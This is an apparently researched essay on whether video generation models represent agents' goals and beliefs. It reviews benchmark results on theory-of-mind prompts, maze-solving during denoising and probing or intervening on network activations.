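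Li's team names the error but doesn't report how often it occurs. A generator that always made its characters omniscient would get the true-belief half of each pair right and the false-belief half wrong, so it would score about 50% on prompts that vary a belief and much better on prompts that vary a desire. Veo 3.1 scored 58.3% on belief, 58.6% on perception and 61.6% on desire. Omniscience can't explain most of its mistakes, because it had nearly as much trouble when only a character's desire varied.

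A character who acts on facts he couldn't know may still be pursuing a goal. If the man wants his keys and walks to the drawer where they are, some link between "keys" and that drawer has shaped his behaviour, but a record of what he believes is missing. The clip is still better evidence for a goal representation than one in which he stands still, and counting it simply as a failure would hide that.

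A clip about a false belief can also fail in the opposite way. The man might open the box where he believes the object is and find it there, although the picture placed it elsewhere. His action is right, but the scene has changed to make his belief true, so the benchmark scores world-state maintenance separately. Kling got both the action and the world state right in 46.1% of clips, the highest share of the models tested.

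### Psychology experiments as prompts

Peng and colleagues started with thirty experiments from developmental and social psychology and picked fifteen that fit into a clip of five to ten seconds. Language models wrote the prompts and checked that they described only visible behaviour. Each experiment has three prompts at each of three levels of difficulty, so the main test has 135 prompts. Eight generators received them as text without a picture.

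Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each clip reproduced the psychological phenomenon, followed the prompt, showed socially coherent behaviour, gave clear cues such as gaze and gesture, and looked visually plausible. The score is the share of these five yes-or-no questions answered yes, so a clip can earn points even if no character behaves as intended. In one example, a woman's glance was supposed to draw a man's attention to a drawer, but the clip showed the pair looking at each other and talking. It still scored 20% because it looked plausible. LTX-1.0's overall score of 27.6% is not far above that.

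| Generator | Overall (%) | Detour reaching (%) | Tool selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 85.0 |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 48.6 | 45.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8 | 31.4 | 17.5 |
| LTX-1.0 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 30.0 |

Two of the fifteen tasks concern goal-directed action. Tool selection requires the right tool for the job. Detour reaching, a task from infant research, puts an obstacle between a character and an object, and is the closest task in either benchmark to the dog behind the fence. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored much lower on detour reaching than on tool selection. If generators rely on familiar associations, one would expect this gap, because hammers often appear near nails in footage, while the route around an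 obstacle depends on where the obstacle is.

The samples are too small to put much weight on this. Seven of the eight detour scores are multiples of 1/35, which suggests seven clips with five answers each. If so, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 differ by two yes-or-no answers, and the averages don't show how often the character went round the obstacle.

None of the fifteen short tasks comes from the benchmark's category for mental-state reasoning. In the closest task, one character has to help another based on what that person can see. Sora 2 Pro scored 84.4% on it and Veo 3.1 scored 53.3%. The false-belief experiments need a longer story, so Peng's team put them in a second set with 30-second clips.

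The supplement to the conference version, *SVBench* (2026), gives results for that set, but only for three specialised long-video models. The set's best-known task is the Sally-Anne test, in which someone hides an object, leaves, and comes back after another person has moved it. The returning character should look in the original place, falsely believing the object is still there. Self-Forcing scored 40.0%, LongLive 33.3% and SkyReels-V2 6.7%. On the Smarties task, another classic false-belief test, no model scored above 20.0%.

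Each of these figures comes from three clips and fifteen yes-or-no answers, so 40.0% means six yeses and 6.7% means one. Some clips never set up the situation they were meant to test. In a LongLive clip that *SVBench* describes, a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue box and is supposed to leave the room while a girl moves the toy to a red bag. The woman never leaves, and the toy keeps appearing in the box. She has no false belief to act on, so the clip is better evidence of how well LongLive follows a sequence of instructions than of whether its characters act on their beliefs.

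Peng and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models fail systematically at inference from beliefs. Their results don't support this, because they didn't run the false-belief tests on Sora 2 Pro or Veo 3.1. MindWorldBench offers better evidence for Veo 3.1, which did about as well there with beliefs as with desires.

### Prompts that give away the answer, and the judges

Several SVBench prompts partly reveal what should happen. In the easy version of a comforting task, a woman kneels before a crying girl and opens her arms, which leaves the generator little to infer. In the medium version of a gaze-following task, the boy already seems to notice the woman's shift in attention. Even in Peng and colleagues' example of a corrected, neutral prompt, the helper notices a man struggling to reach a book and walks towards the shelf.

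The hard prompts are a cleaner test because they remove the hints. For the comforting task, the hard prompt mentions a crying girl, a dropped ice cream and a woman at the other end of the bench. If hints explained the scores, the scores should fall without them. Hailuo 02's score did fall, from 62.6% on easy prompts to 49.8% on hard ones, as did Kling's, from 58.0% to 44.6%. But Sora 2 Pro's rose from 73.8% to 79.4% and Veo 3.1's from 66.6% to 75.8%, so hints can't explain why these two systems scored highest.

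Both benchmarks rely on a vision-language model to recognise what a character has done. Li's team checked theirs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 clips, and it agreed with the majority of ten human experts on intention accuracy 92% of the time. The eleven generators had an average intention accuracy of about 29%, so if the sample resembled the full set, a judge that failed every clip would agree with the experts about 71% of the time. That makes 92% less impressive than it sounds, but it is still clearly better than 71%, and errors of this size couldn't account for the gap between LTX2.3's result and Veo's.

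For SVBench, ten people, some of them project members, scored 160 clips with the same five questions. The human and automatic scores showed similar trends, but people were more lenient about cues and picture quality and stricter about whether the experiment had succeeded and whether the behaviour made social sense. The automatic scores on those last two questions, which matter most here, are therefore probably too high.

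Judges of this kind are known to have trouble with motives. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SocialReasonBench*, gave vision-language models 532 multiple-choice questions about scenes from a video game with branching storylines. Gemini 3 Pro identified characters' intentions 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people, and predicted their next actions 67% of the time, compared with 88% for people. The judge in MindWorldBench mostly has to see which of two predefined actions took place. SVBench's judge has a harder job, because helping or comforting can take many forms and the judge has to decide whether a given clip counts.

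### A language model in front of the generator

A high score may be partly due to a separate language model, which many video services use to expand the user's prompt before the video network receives it. If the prompt describes a woman with a dry throat and a glass of water, the language model might add that she picks up the glass and drinks. The video network would then be following an instruction, because the language model would already have inferred the action from her motive.

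Researchers can't always switch off a video generator's built-in prompt rewriter. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) tests its own prompt-rewriting method only on models that have open weights or let users turn off the built-in rewriter. It therefore covers Wan2.2, Wan2.5 and Wan2.6-Flash but not Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro, Sora 2 or Veo 3.1. For Wan2.5 and Wan2.6-Flash, it also reports results with the built-in rewriter on. Tests of mental states need this comparison between rewriting on and off, but neither Li's team nor Peng's makes it.

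Rewriting the prompt can make a difference. *RULER-Bench* (2025), which tests whether generated videos obey the rules of a situation, used OpenAI's o3 to write the expected outcome into each prompt, based on an explanation supplied with the task. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 then followed the rules much better, though they still made many mistakes. The improvement suggests that any built-in rewriting had not already supplied those outcomes. But the tasks included science and game strategy, and a language model is more likely to predict, without being told, that a thirsty woman will drink.

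Rewriting could also explain why Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 did better on SVBench's harder prompts, because a sparse prompt leaves more for a language model to fill in. Peng and colleagues instead suggest that these generators can infer a lot from little and that extra cues are hard to fit into a short clip. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a study of Google's Veo models, addresses this problem by checking whether a language model could have found the answer alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve key tasks from the study. The check is useful for visual puzzles such as mazes, but less so for characters' behaviour, because a language model can easily work out what a thirsty person will do. To find out whether the rewriter supplied that behaviour, researchers would have to turn it off or read the text that the video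 network receives.

They can do this with open models such as Wan2.2 and CogVideoX, whose weights anyone can run, but open models provide the weakest evidence of sensitivity to motives. The best open model in MindWorldBench reached an intention accuracy of about 29%. Two commercial models, Runway Gen-4 and Hailuo 2.3, did worse than most of the open ones.

### What a right or wrong action can show

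If a generator with no rewriter shows the woman drinking when her throat is dry and taking the blanket when she is cold, information about her motive has influenced her behaviour. That meets part of the requirement for a goal representation. But captions often mention thirst and drinking together, so a network could link the phrase "dry throat" to the usual movements of drinking without any state that represents the water as her goal.

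MindWorldBench changes the character's motive while keeping the picture fixed. To distinguish a goal from a learned movement, researchers would also need to rearrange the picture without changing the motive. They could move the glass to the other side of the table or behind the blanket, and see whether her hand goes to the glass or to the place where glasses usually stand. Infants make a similar distinction. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites work by Stojnić and colleagues, who found that infants expect an agent to go for an object, while AI models often predict that it will return to a location.

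Judges also have to look at how the character reaches the outcome. A clip that ends with the glass in the woman's hand is poor evidence of a goal if the glass slid across the table to her by itself. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports that Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 reached the correct final frame in 66% and 70% of visual reasoning tasks, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be right.

A wrong action is hard to interpret unless researchers know whether the generator can draw the right one. They could add a third prompt to each pair that simply tells the woman to drink. If she drinks when told to but not when her throat is dry, the generator has failed to get from the motive to the action. If she fails to drink in both cases, the generator may have trouble drawing hands and glasses. Even the first result wouldn't prove that the network doesn't represent what she wants, since it might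 have a representation that doesn't influence her movement.

Familiar scripts are also most useful to a generator in everyday human scenes. Scenes with animals would help, and SVBench's rules allow them, but its results don't report them separately from scenes with people. Moving shapes like those in Heider and Simmel's film would remove most of the familiar scripts. Recent papers use such shapes for other purposes. *fog* (2026) animates them by combining functions in computer code, and *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can infer intentions from moving triangles. A similar test of a video generator could use prompts in which a triangle wants to reach a disc on the far side of a wall, with the opening in a different place each time.

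## How a character's route forms during generation

Mazes are the closest existing test to a triangle looking for the opening in a wall. They involve few familiar scripts, the first frame fixes the layout, and a program can check every move. For *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 a maze and prompted it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. In 78% of the 5×5 mazes, at least one of ten attempts succeeded. For Veo 2, the previous version, the figure was 14%, and it often made illegal moves early in the clip. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3's 78% would mean that only about one attempt in seven succeeded. If some were easier than others, the average would be higher.

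Newer systems vary a lot. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduced a collection of mazes called VR-Bench and rated clips on how faithfully they preserved the maze and how well they obeyed its rules. On ordinary mazes, Sora 2 scored 96.5 for fidelity and 3.9 for obeying the rules, while Veo 3.1 Pro scored 80.5 and 2.5.

### Do frames work like steps of reasoning?

Language models often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought. The DeepMind team suggested that video could serve the same purpose because it changes the scene a little in each frame, and called this chain-of-frames. In *Can World Simulators Reason?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) express this idea as a formula in which each frame is one step of reasoning that depends on the question and all the frames before it.

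This describes a sequential generator. A joint generator forms the frame in which the circle arrives at the same time as the frame in which it sets off. The DeepMind results also give some reason for doubt, because Nano Banana, a Google model that edits single pictures, matched or outperformed Veo 3 on rectangular mazes without producing any intermediate frames, although it failed on every irregular maze.

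Generating frames in order may even be a handicap. Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, point out that once a sequential generator has drawn a wrong turn, every later frame must continue from it. They built a modified version that outlines the whole clip before filling in the frames. The outline stays partly noisy, so several continuations remain possible. On six kinds of puzzle, including mazes, the modified version solved 60.3%, compared with 34.2% for an ordinary sequential generator trained on the same videos. This fits their argument, but the outline may also help in ways unrelated to revising mistakes.

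### Reading the route from an unfinished clip

To find out when a route appears, researchers decode the clean-sample estimate, which follows from the training formula. The noisy latents are zₖ = (1 − k) · z₀ + k · ε, and the correct velocity is ε − z₀. Subtracting k times the velocity from the latents cancels the noise and leaves z₀. The network's velocity is only a prediction, so the same subtraction gives a guess at the finished clip:

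ẑ₀ = zₖ − k · v(zₖ, k, c)

Papers often write this as x̂₀ = x_t − t · v(x_t, t), where x is the latents and t is the noise level. Suppose one number in the latents of a real clip is 2 and the noise drawn for it is −1. At a noise level of 0.75, the mixture is −0.25 and the correct velocity is −3. Subtracting 0.75 × (−3) from −0.25 gives the original 2.

The decoder can turn this guess into a video at any denoising step. Early guesses are blurry but cover the whole clip, so researchers can compare the character's entire route from one step to the next.

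### An elf, a gift and frozen lakes

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) used this method on more than 480 mazes. Some came from VR-Bench and the others from Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a gift without entering a lake. The grids ranged from 4×4 to 10×10 squares. Two open models animated the elf: Wan2.2-14B, which takes 40 denoising steps, and a version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 that its developers had trained to finish in eight. Both made clips of about five seconds. The prompt specified that the elf should move towards the gift and avoid the lakes, so the models did not have to infer the goal.

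To compare an early estimate with the finished clip, Newman and colleagues used a measure that tolerates a faint or noisy picture. For each square of the grid, they counted how many pixels differed from the background over the whole clip. Arranging the counts in a list gives one vector m for the estimate and another for the finished clip, and the similarity between them is

C = (m_step · m_final) / (‖m_step‖ ‖m_final‖)

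A value of 1 means that movement is distributed over the squares in the same way in both clips, and 0 means that no square has movement in both. With Wan2.2, the average similarity over 163 mazes of size 4×4 was 93% at step 5 and nearly 100% at step 10. Clips of the same maze from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 32%, so the high figures aren't just due to every route starting in the same corner.

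The route appears while the latents are still mostly noise. Wan2.2's schedule lowers the noise slowly at first. The standard formula, with the setting that Newman and colleagues used, gives a noise level k of about 0.97 after five steps.

However, a similarity of 93% doesn't mean that 93% of the routes are final. In a 4×4 maze, for example, two seven-square routes from corner to corner might share only their first and last squares. If the early estimate shows the eventual route at 70% strength and the other at 30%, and a faint elf counts for proportionally less in the measure, the similarity is 94% even though the second route is still there.

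### How far the initial noise fixes the route

The usual sampling procedure adds no randomness after the start, so the same prompt, picture and seed always give the same clip, including the character's route. Newman and colleagues tested how much the route changes if the process is disturbed. They took the estimate at a chosen step, mixed noise back into it and denoised it again. The new routes differed from the originals by at most 25%, compared with 68% for different seeds. Most of the route stayed the same even when they added the noise after a single step. The route changed more when they added the noise earlier or used a larger maze.

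Finishing every clip is therefore wasteful. If the elf is already heading into a lake at step 5, the other 35 steps will mostly sharpen that picture.

### Why long routes fail

Route length predicted failure much better than the number of lakes did. On 8×8 grids, route length had a correlation of −0.81 with success, while the share of squares covered by lakes had almost none. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes of up to nine moves but solved fewer than 10% of those with 13 or more. Newman and colleagues put the threshold at about 12 moves.

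They suspect the clip is too short for the elf to finish. That may be part of the explanation, but HunyuanVideo's clips are equally long, and its success rate was already near zero beyond nine squares. It also broke the rules more often, even in small mazes.

Lakes block wrong turns as well as right ones, which makes the result for lakes less surprising. In a grid that is more than three-quarters water, the elf may have only one corridor to follow. Newman's team built a few such mazes, and 69% of seeds produced a solution. They also built decoy mazes, in which the gift was close to the elf but a lake lay directly between them. Going around the lake took just four or five moves, but only 6% of seeds produced a solution. In the most common failure, the elf walked straight into the lake.

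These decoy mazes resemble the earlier example of a dog that has to turn away from the ball to find the gate. Newman and colleagues argue that the model can plan a route of this length but is drawn to the nearby gift. The results also fit a generator that moves the elf towards the gift over whatever open ground is available, without comparing routes. That rule would work in a narrow corridor and fail at a decoy, but it would also have to account for the few seeds in which the elf went round the lake. Four decoy mazes are too few to decide between these explanations.

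### A search outside the generator

Newman and colleagues used the early estimates to build a search method. It starts many clips from different seeds, runs each for a few steps, decodes the estimates and scores the routes. It then finishes only the best ones. With a budget of B passes through the network, T steps for a full clip, τ steps for a trial and K clips to finish, the number of seeds it can try is

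N = ⌊(B − K · T) / τ⌋ + K

With 400 passes, Wan2.2 can generate ten complete clips, or it can run 73 seeds for five steps each and then finish one of them.

The program that scores the routes, called the verifier, knows where the elf, the gift and the lakes are. Its score is

score = 1 − d(end, gift) / d(start, gift) − 0.5 · λ

where d is the distance in squares, counted along rows and columns, and λ is the share of frames in which the elf is in a lake. An elf that reaches the gift legally scores 1. One that gets halfway and stops scores 0.5. If the elf reaches the gift but spends a fifth of the clip in a lake, it scores 0.9, so a shortcut through the water can beat an unfinished legal route. The verifier nevertheless worked well. In 4×4 mazes, seeds chosen at random succeeded 40.7% of the time, while at least one of the verifier's two favourites succeeded in 90.7% of mazes. Perfect choices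 from the same seeds would have reached 92.0%.

Choosing among seeds doesn't help when none of them produces a full solution. For longer mazes, the method starts a new clip from a frame in which the elf has made legal progress, then repeats the search from there, for up to three clips in all. On mazes of 10 to 13 moves, the success rate was 7.3% when every clip was finished and the best one kept, 16.4% when searching among seeds, and 67.3% when searching with linked clips. These percentages match 4, 9 and 37 mazes out of 55.

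The rise from 7% to 67% is partly due to extra computation, since the linked clips could use 1,200 passes and the other methods 400. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because Newman and colleagues elsewhere give Wan2.2 a success rate of 46% on routes of length 10 to 12, which is hard to reconcile with 16.4% for lengths 10 to 13.

The combined system plans in the full sense, because it compares candidate routes by whether they reach the gift and acts on the comparison. The verifier does the comparing, using a gift location that people specified. The generator supplies the candidates, which is a considerable contribution because the verifier can't find a legal route that no seed produces. But the generator could supply them without comparing anything.

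### Several routes in one estimate

Evidence for a search inside the generator would have to come from the denoising itself. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report what they think is such evidence. They mainly studied a version of Wan2.2 trained further on visual puzzles. In the model's early estimates of the video, a robot in a maze takes the upper and lower routes at once, and the upper one then fades. A plant moves towards four shelves before it settles on one. In tic-tac-toe, several squares light up as possible winning moves. The researchers inspected 200 examples by eye and found overlapping alternatives of this kind in 72%.

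They compare this to breadth-first search, which extends all possible routes together and drops those that fail. In their view, the model reasons over the denoising steps, not over the frames, and they call this chain-of-steps. They also describe cases where the model's first estimate contains a mistake that it later corrects, such as a rotated stack with the wrong number of cubes.

To test the idea, researchers replaced latents with fresh noise during generation, either in every frame at a single denoising step or in a single frame at every step. The model normally scored 0.685 on the puzzle benchmark. Adding noise to every frame at one step brought the score below 0.3, but adding it to one frame throughout did much less harm, because the network could restore that frame from its neighbours.

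The second result counts against a strict chain of frames, in which losing one frame should spoil every later one. The first result is weaker evidence for reasoning. Replacing all the latents destroys the whole unfinished clip, including the walls and the robot, so it would also damage a clip that involves no reasoning, such as rain on a window. At the first step the latents are pure noise, so replacing them is the same as choosing another seed.

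In two further experiments, Wang's team tested how much the model's performance depends on the number of frames and denoising steps. A version that kept only the first and last frames after a few steps scored 0.581, and one with 17 frames scored 0.663. Intermediate frames therefore help, but the model keeps most of its performance without a long series of them. Reducing the denoising steps from 50 to four lowered the score only to 0.605. If the model searches, much of that search must fit into very few passes. The four-step version also used its puzzle training at half strength, which may explain some of the loss.

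### Why a denoiser would show several routes anyway

Overlapping routes are what the training loss should produce even if nothing searches. Under squared error, the ideal velocity is the average of ε − z₀ over all the clips, each with its own noise, that could have produced the same noisy latents. Putting that average into the formula for the estimate gives

ẑ₀ = E[z₀ | zₖ, c]

The clean-sample estimate is the average of all the finished clips that are still possible. If the robot takes the upper route in half of them and the lower route in the other half, the average shows a faint robot on each route.

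The smallest possible "video" makes this easy to see. Let it be a single number, +1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower, with both equally common in training. The ideal estimate is

ẑ₀ = tanh((1 − k) · zₖ / k²)

At k = 1 this is 0, midway between the two routes. Suppose the seed gives a starting value of 0.5. As denoising proceeds in small steps, the probability of the upper route rises to 53% at k = 0.9, 62% at k = 0.7, 83% at k = 0.5 and 97% at k = 0.4. A starting value of −0.5 leads to the lower route in the same way. Both routes are present early, then one gradually fades, and the initial noise determines which. The formula produces this pattern without a maze, a goal or any comparison of routes. A real route affects thousands of latent numbers, which together provide far more evidence than one number does, so the choice can settle while the noise is still heavy.

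Wang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that ordinary blur and ghosting have no clear meaning, whereas the alternatives they saw were coherent and suited the task. They also counted the alternatives at each step and found more in the model trained on puzzles than in general video models. They don't treat several outcomes alone as reasoning, which in their view requires selecting and refining a solution.

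Averaging can explain the first two points. An average of two coherent clips contains two coherent routes. Training on solved puzzles would concentrate the possible clips on a few sensible solutions, so the average would show distinct alternatives where a general model shows a blur. Corrected mistakes are harder to explain, because an ideal average should not favour an answer that the task rules out. But real networks are imperfect, and Wang's team doesn't report how often a right answer turned into a wrong one.

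Averaging doesn't rule out planning. The ideal average includes only clips that fit the prompt and the picture. If every training clip showed a solved maze, dead ends should never appear in the estimate, so the network would need some way to determine which routes get through. It might compare routes within a single pass, but the overlapping routes aren't evidence that it does.

### Early or late?

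The two teams seem to disagree about when the route is settled. Newman and colleagues find it largely in place by step 5 of 40. Wang and colleagues find that their model is most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30 of 50, which they interpret as the point when the model has nearly reached its conclusion.

The experiments measure different things. Newman's team kept the estimate when it added noise, so what the network had already computed could survive. Wang's team discarded the latents. Doing so at step 25 erases a route even if it was settled at step 5, and by then fewer steps remain to form another. The route could therefore be settled early even if the output is highly sensitive to losing the latents in the middle steps.

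The models and tasks also differ. Newman's team used Wan2.2 without puzzle training, and its 93% comes from the smallest mazes. In 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, the best time to score the routes was later, around step 10 or 15. Wang's 200 examples included rotations, patterns and moving objects, some of which may take longer to settle than an elf's walk across four squares. A faint alternative can also remain visible when the similarity is already above 90%, as in the calculation with two routes. Running both measurements on the same mazes, with and without the puzzle training, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

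### Separating search from sampling

An experiment could test the different predictions that sampling and search make about dead ends. For each maze, researchers would generate several hundred clips, measure how strongly a given dead end shows up in each estimate, and average this strength over all the seeds at every step.

For an ideal sampler, the dead end's average strength across seeds stays the same throughout denoising and equals the share of finished clips that enter it. Each seed drifts towards one route or another, but these changes cancel out in the average. In a search, dead ends would start among the candidates and weaken because they fail. Suppose the dead end's average strength is 40% at step 3. If 40% of finished clips enter it, denoising has only picked among the possible routes, but if 10% do, the later steps have removed wrong routes.

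Guidance would have to be off, because it strengthens the prompt, and a stronger prompt for the elf to reach the gift could make dead ends fade without any search. Newman and colleagues used guidance with both models. An imperfect network might also draw dead ends early because it handles heavy noise badly, so a decline in dead ends wouldn't be enough on its own to show search.

Researchers could then vary the depth of the dead end while keeping the grid, the elf and the junction the same. A search that extends routes over successive denoising steps should take longer to reject a deep dead end than a shallow one. Larger mazes settled later in Newman's experiments, but the elf is also smaller in a larger grid and harder to see through the noise.

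Researchers could also intervene while two routes are still visible, replacing the maze image with one where a lake blocks the far end of the stronger route. If the elf switches to the other route, the choice depends on whether the route gets through. If it walks into the lake, the network is probably just completing the stronger image. A switch alone would not prove that the network searches, since it might recognise a blocked route in one pass without comparing it with another. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring the network's internal activity, perhaps starting with the middle layers, which Wang and colleagues found matter most to the outcome.

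### A denoiser designed to plan

Denoising can be part of a planner. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner called Diffuser, which generates tables of numbers instead of pictures. Each column holds a body's state, such as its position, at one moment and the action it takes then. The network learns from recorded movements with the same kind of squared-error loss as a video generator.

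Diffuser denoises all the columns together, because the right first move depends on where the path has to end. To set a goal, the program overwrites the first column's position with the starting point and the last column's with the destination after every denoising step. The network fills in the columns between them to fit both ends. Each pass only makes neighbouring moments consistent, but many passes make the whole path consistent. A model trained only on straight paths could join pieces of two of them into a V.

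For the maze experiments, Diffuser learned from recordings of trips between random locations. It scored between 113.9 and 123.0 in three mazes, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. When the destination changed in every trial, Diffuser did slightly better without retraining, while the average score of the best competing learned method fell from 47.0 to 16.9. Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser only to predict the results of actions, with a conventional program doing the planning. That combination did no better than random, so accurate prediction alone doesn't explain Diffuser's success.

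Another version of Diffuser guides paths toward high reward instead of a fixed destination. A second network predicts how much reward a path will bring, and each denoising step shifts the path in the direction that raises the prediction. This comes closer to choosing by comparison, since the program uses information about which nearby paths have higher predicted reward. The version with a fixed end point samples one of the paths that lead to the goal without comparing complete routes. It still produces a new route when the goal changes, which is much of what people want from a planner.

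A video generator might therefore do some of what a planner does without searching. But Diffuser's users give it the destination as coordinates, and the program enforces that destination at every step. Wan2.2 receives a picture of a gift and the words "toward the gift", and nothing guarantees that the elf reaches it. In some failed clips, the gift moved to the elf instead. Diffuser had also learned from many trips through the maze it was tested in, while the elf's mazes were new to the video models.

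Researchers could bring the two cases closer by fixing the last frame of a video as well as the first. In a decoy maze, the last frame would show the elf beside the gift with the lake unchanged. If the elf went round the water, the generator could find the detour when given the end point. If the elf still walked straight through, the generator would be having difficulty finding the route.

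## Looking for goals inside the network

Early estimates of a clip show where a character's route goes, but not what in the network produced that route. To find the cause, researchers have to examine the activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the previous layer's output. Wan2.2-14B has 40 layers, which all run at every denoising step. A goal representation, such as a state that makes a dog seek the ball and not the stick, would have to be a pattern in these numbers.

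### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for the dog's target, researchers would generate many clips, record one layer's activations as a long list of numbers a, and label each clip "ball" or "stick". The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight:

p(ball) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b until this probability is high for the ball clips and low for the stick clips. The video network doesn't change. If the probe also gets new clips right, the layer contains information about the dog's target.

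The network may still not use that information. The word "ball" in the prompt affects the activations, so a probe could detect the word even if the dog would have run the same way without it in the prompt. If the ball is usually on the left in the training clips, a probe can also pick up the dog's direction instead of its target.

Some controls can catch such mistakes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) probes the generator LTX-Video at four depths and ten noise levels. As controls, it disturbs the timing of the input clips and trains one type of probe on random labels. A probe that does well on clips with disturbed timing probably relies on how things look rather than how they move.

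No control of this kind shows that the network uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activations while the clip is forming and watch the output. Adding random noise to a layer shows only that the layer matters for something. A more specific change would be

a′ = a + α · (m_stick − m_ball)

where m_ball and m_stick are the average activations in the two kinds of clip and α sets the strength of the change. This is one way to carry out the swap of ball and stick.

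### What probes have found

In 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used linear probes on an image diffusion model to read out depth, the distance of each part of a scene from the viewer (cited in Ghorbani, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, 2026). Research on video generators has since concentrated on physics.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether three generators distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that changes shape. To obtain activations for existing clips, they ran the sampler backwards from each clip to noise. Halfway through this process, linear probes on a small Wan model classified 81% of clips correctly, averaged over its layers. Probes on the compressed latents that enter the network did no better than chance. In another test, probes recovered the starting positions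 of simulated balls in flight almost perfectly and their starting velocities nearly as well.

Esmati and colleagues conclude that the network itself constructs the physical information. Ghorbani objects that in this set-up the network computes its activations from the latents and the prompt alone, so the activations can't contain more information about plausibility than those inputs do. To show that the latents do contain this information, Ghorbani measured how much each small region of them changes from frame to frame. A linear readout of those changes picked the right clip out of a pair 78% of the time on one of the two benchmarks. The network apparently makes the information easier to read, which is useful but less surprising than constructing it.

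The same problem affects claims that a generator contains information its output doesn't show. Ghorbani studied models that turn a sentence into the movements of a jointed body, where a program can calculate balance exactly from the joints. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Calculating balance directly from the clean-sample estimate scored only 0.78, which suggested that the layer held extra information. But a flexible, carefully tuned readout of the estimate scored 0.889, and adding the layer to it brought no improvement. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, a prediction that the layers improved by about 0.08 early in denoising.

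When a generator denoises all frames together, the last frame may already show a faint dog standing beside the ball. A probe that reads "ball" from the activations could then be detecting the end of the clip rather than a goal. A search for goals would have to account for this.

*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) lists other uses of video generators' activations, including action recognition, depth estimation and following a point from frame to frame. Action recognition is the closest of these to detecting goals, but it labels a person as "opening a box" whether she opens it to take out her keys or to put them away. Bang and colleagues also used a generator's activations to predict brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. Activations for the next second of video predicted the scans better than the encoded video did,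 especially in higher visual areas. This result is a correlation, and a related generator that only reconstructed what people had seen predicted the scans almost as well (0.30 against 0.33 on their measure of accuracy).

This work shows that activations contain information about a scene's layout, movement and physics, but none of it tests whether they also contain information about a depicted agent's goal. A network could need the same layout, movement and physics information to generate a video of a dog with no particular goal.

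### What changing the layers has shown

Wang and colleagues mapped the strength of activations across the picture at different layers within a single denoising step of Wan2.2. Up to about the ninth layer, the strongest activations cover the background and general layout. In later layers, they increasingly concentrate on the objects mentioned in the prompt. In one puzzle about a network of points and paths, they moved from the background to all the points and paths, and then to the starting point. The researchers infer that early layers handle perception of the scene, middle layers do most of the reasoning, and the last layers prepare the output.

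A map of this kind shows where the network is active but not what it is computing. Swapping activations between runs gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues had the model pick out one object from a pair, such as a cat and a bicycle, on a blank background. They ran two versions of the task and, during the first denoising step, replaced one layer's activations with those from the other version. Swapping a middle layer, somewhere between the 15th and the 35th, made the model pick out the other object. Swaps near the beginning or end of the network did so much less often. The pattern held for all ten pairs and five seeds.

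Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the swap of ball and stick. However, swapping a whole layer swaps everything in it, including where the objects are and what they look like, so it doesn't isolate the choice of target. The scene also had no character in it. The model picked out the cat because the task required it, not because it was depicting a dog that wants the cat.

The second intervention blends activations from three seeds in the first denoising step. Blending layers 20 to 29 raised the model's puzzle score from 0.685 to 0.716, while blending the first ten layers gave 0.688 and blending all of them gave 0.690. These results fit the idea that the middle layers matter most, but a gap of 0.03 between groups of layers is weak evidence because the score varied even more with the number of seeds. It rose to 0.729 with four seeds and fell to 0.675 with six, which is worse than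 no blending.

Esmati and colleagues found that different layers matter. They added noise to one layer at a time throughout generation and used their probes to judge how physically plausible the resulting videos were. In the small Wan model, which has 30 layers, probes detected plausibility best around layer 22, but noise did the most damage around layers 3 to 5. This doesn't necessarily contradict the swap results. Every later layer works on the output of the early ones, so noise in an early layer can disrupt a computation that happens many layers later. A swap inserts activations that still make sense, so it is better than noise for locating a particular piece of information.

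How easily information can be read from a layer is thus a poor guide to how much it influences the video, even for physics, where researchers know what they are looking for. Someone who found a layer from which a dog's target is easy to read would still have to change the encoded target to test whether it affects what the dog does.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether a generator has a goal representation by starting with a picture of a dog between two small pens. A ball lies in the left pen and a stick in the right, and each pen opens only on the side away from the dog. To reach either toy, the dog has to run past it and come back through the opening.

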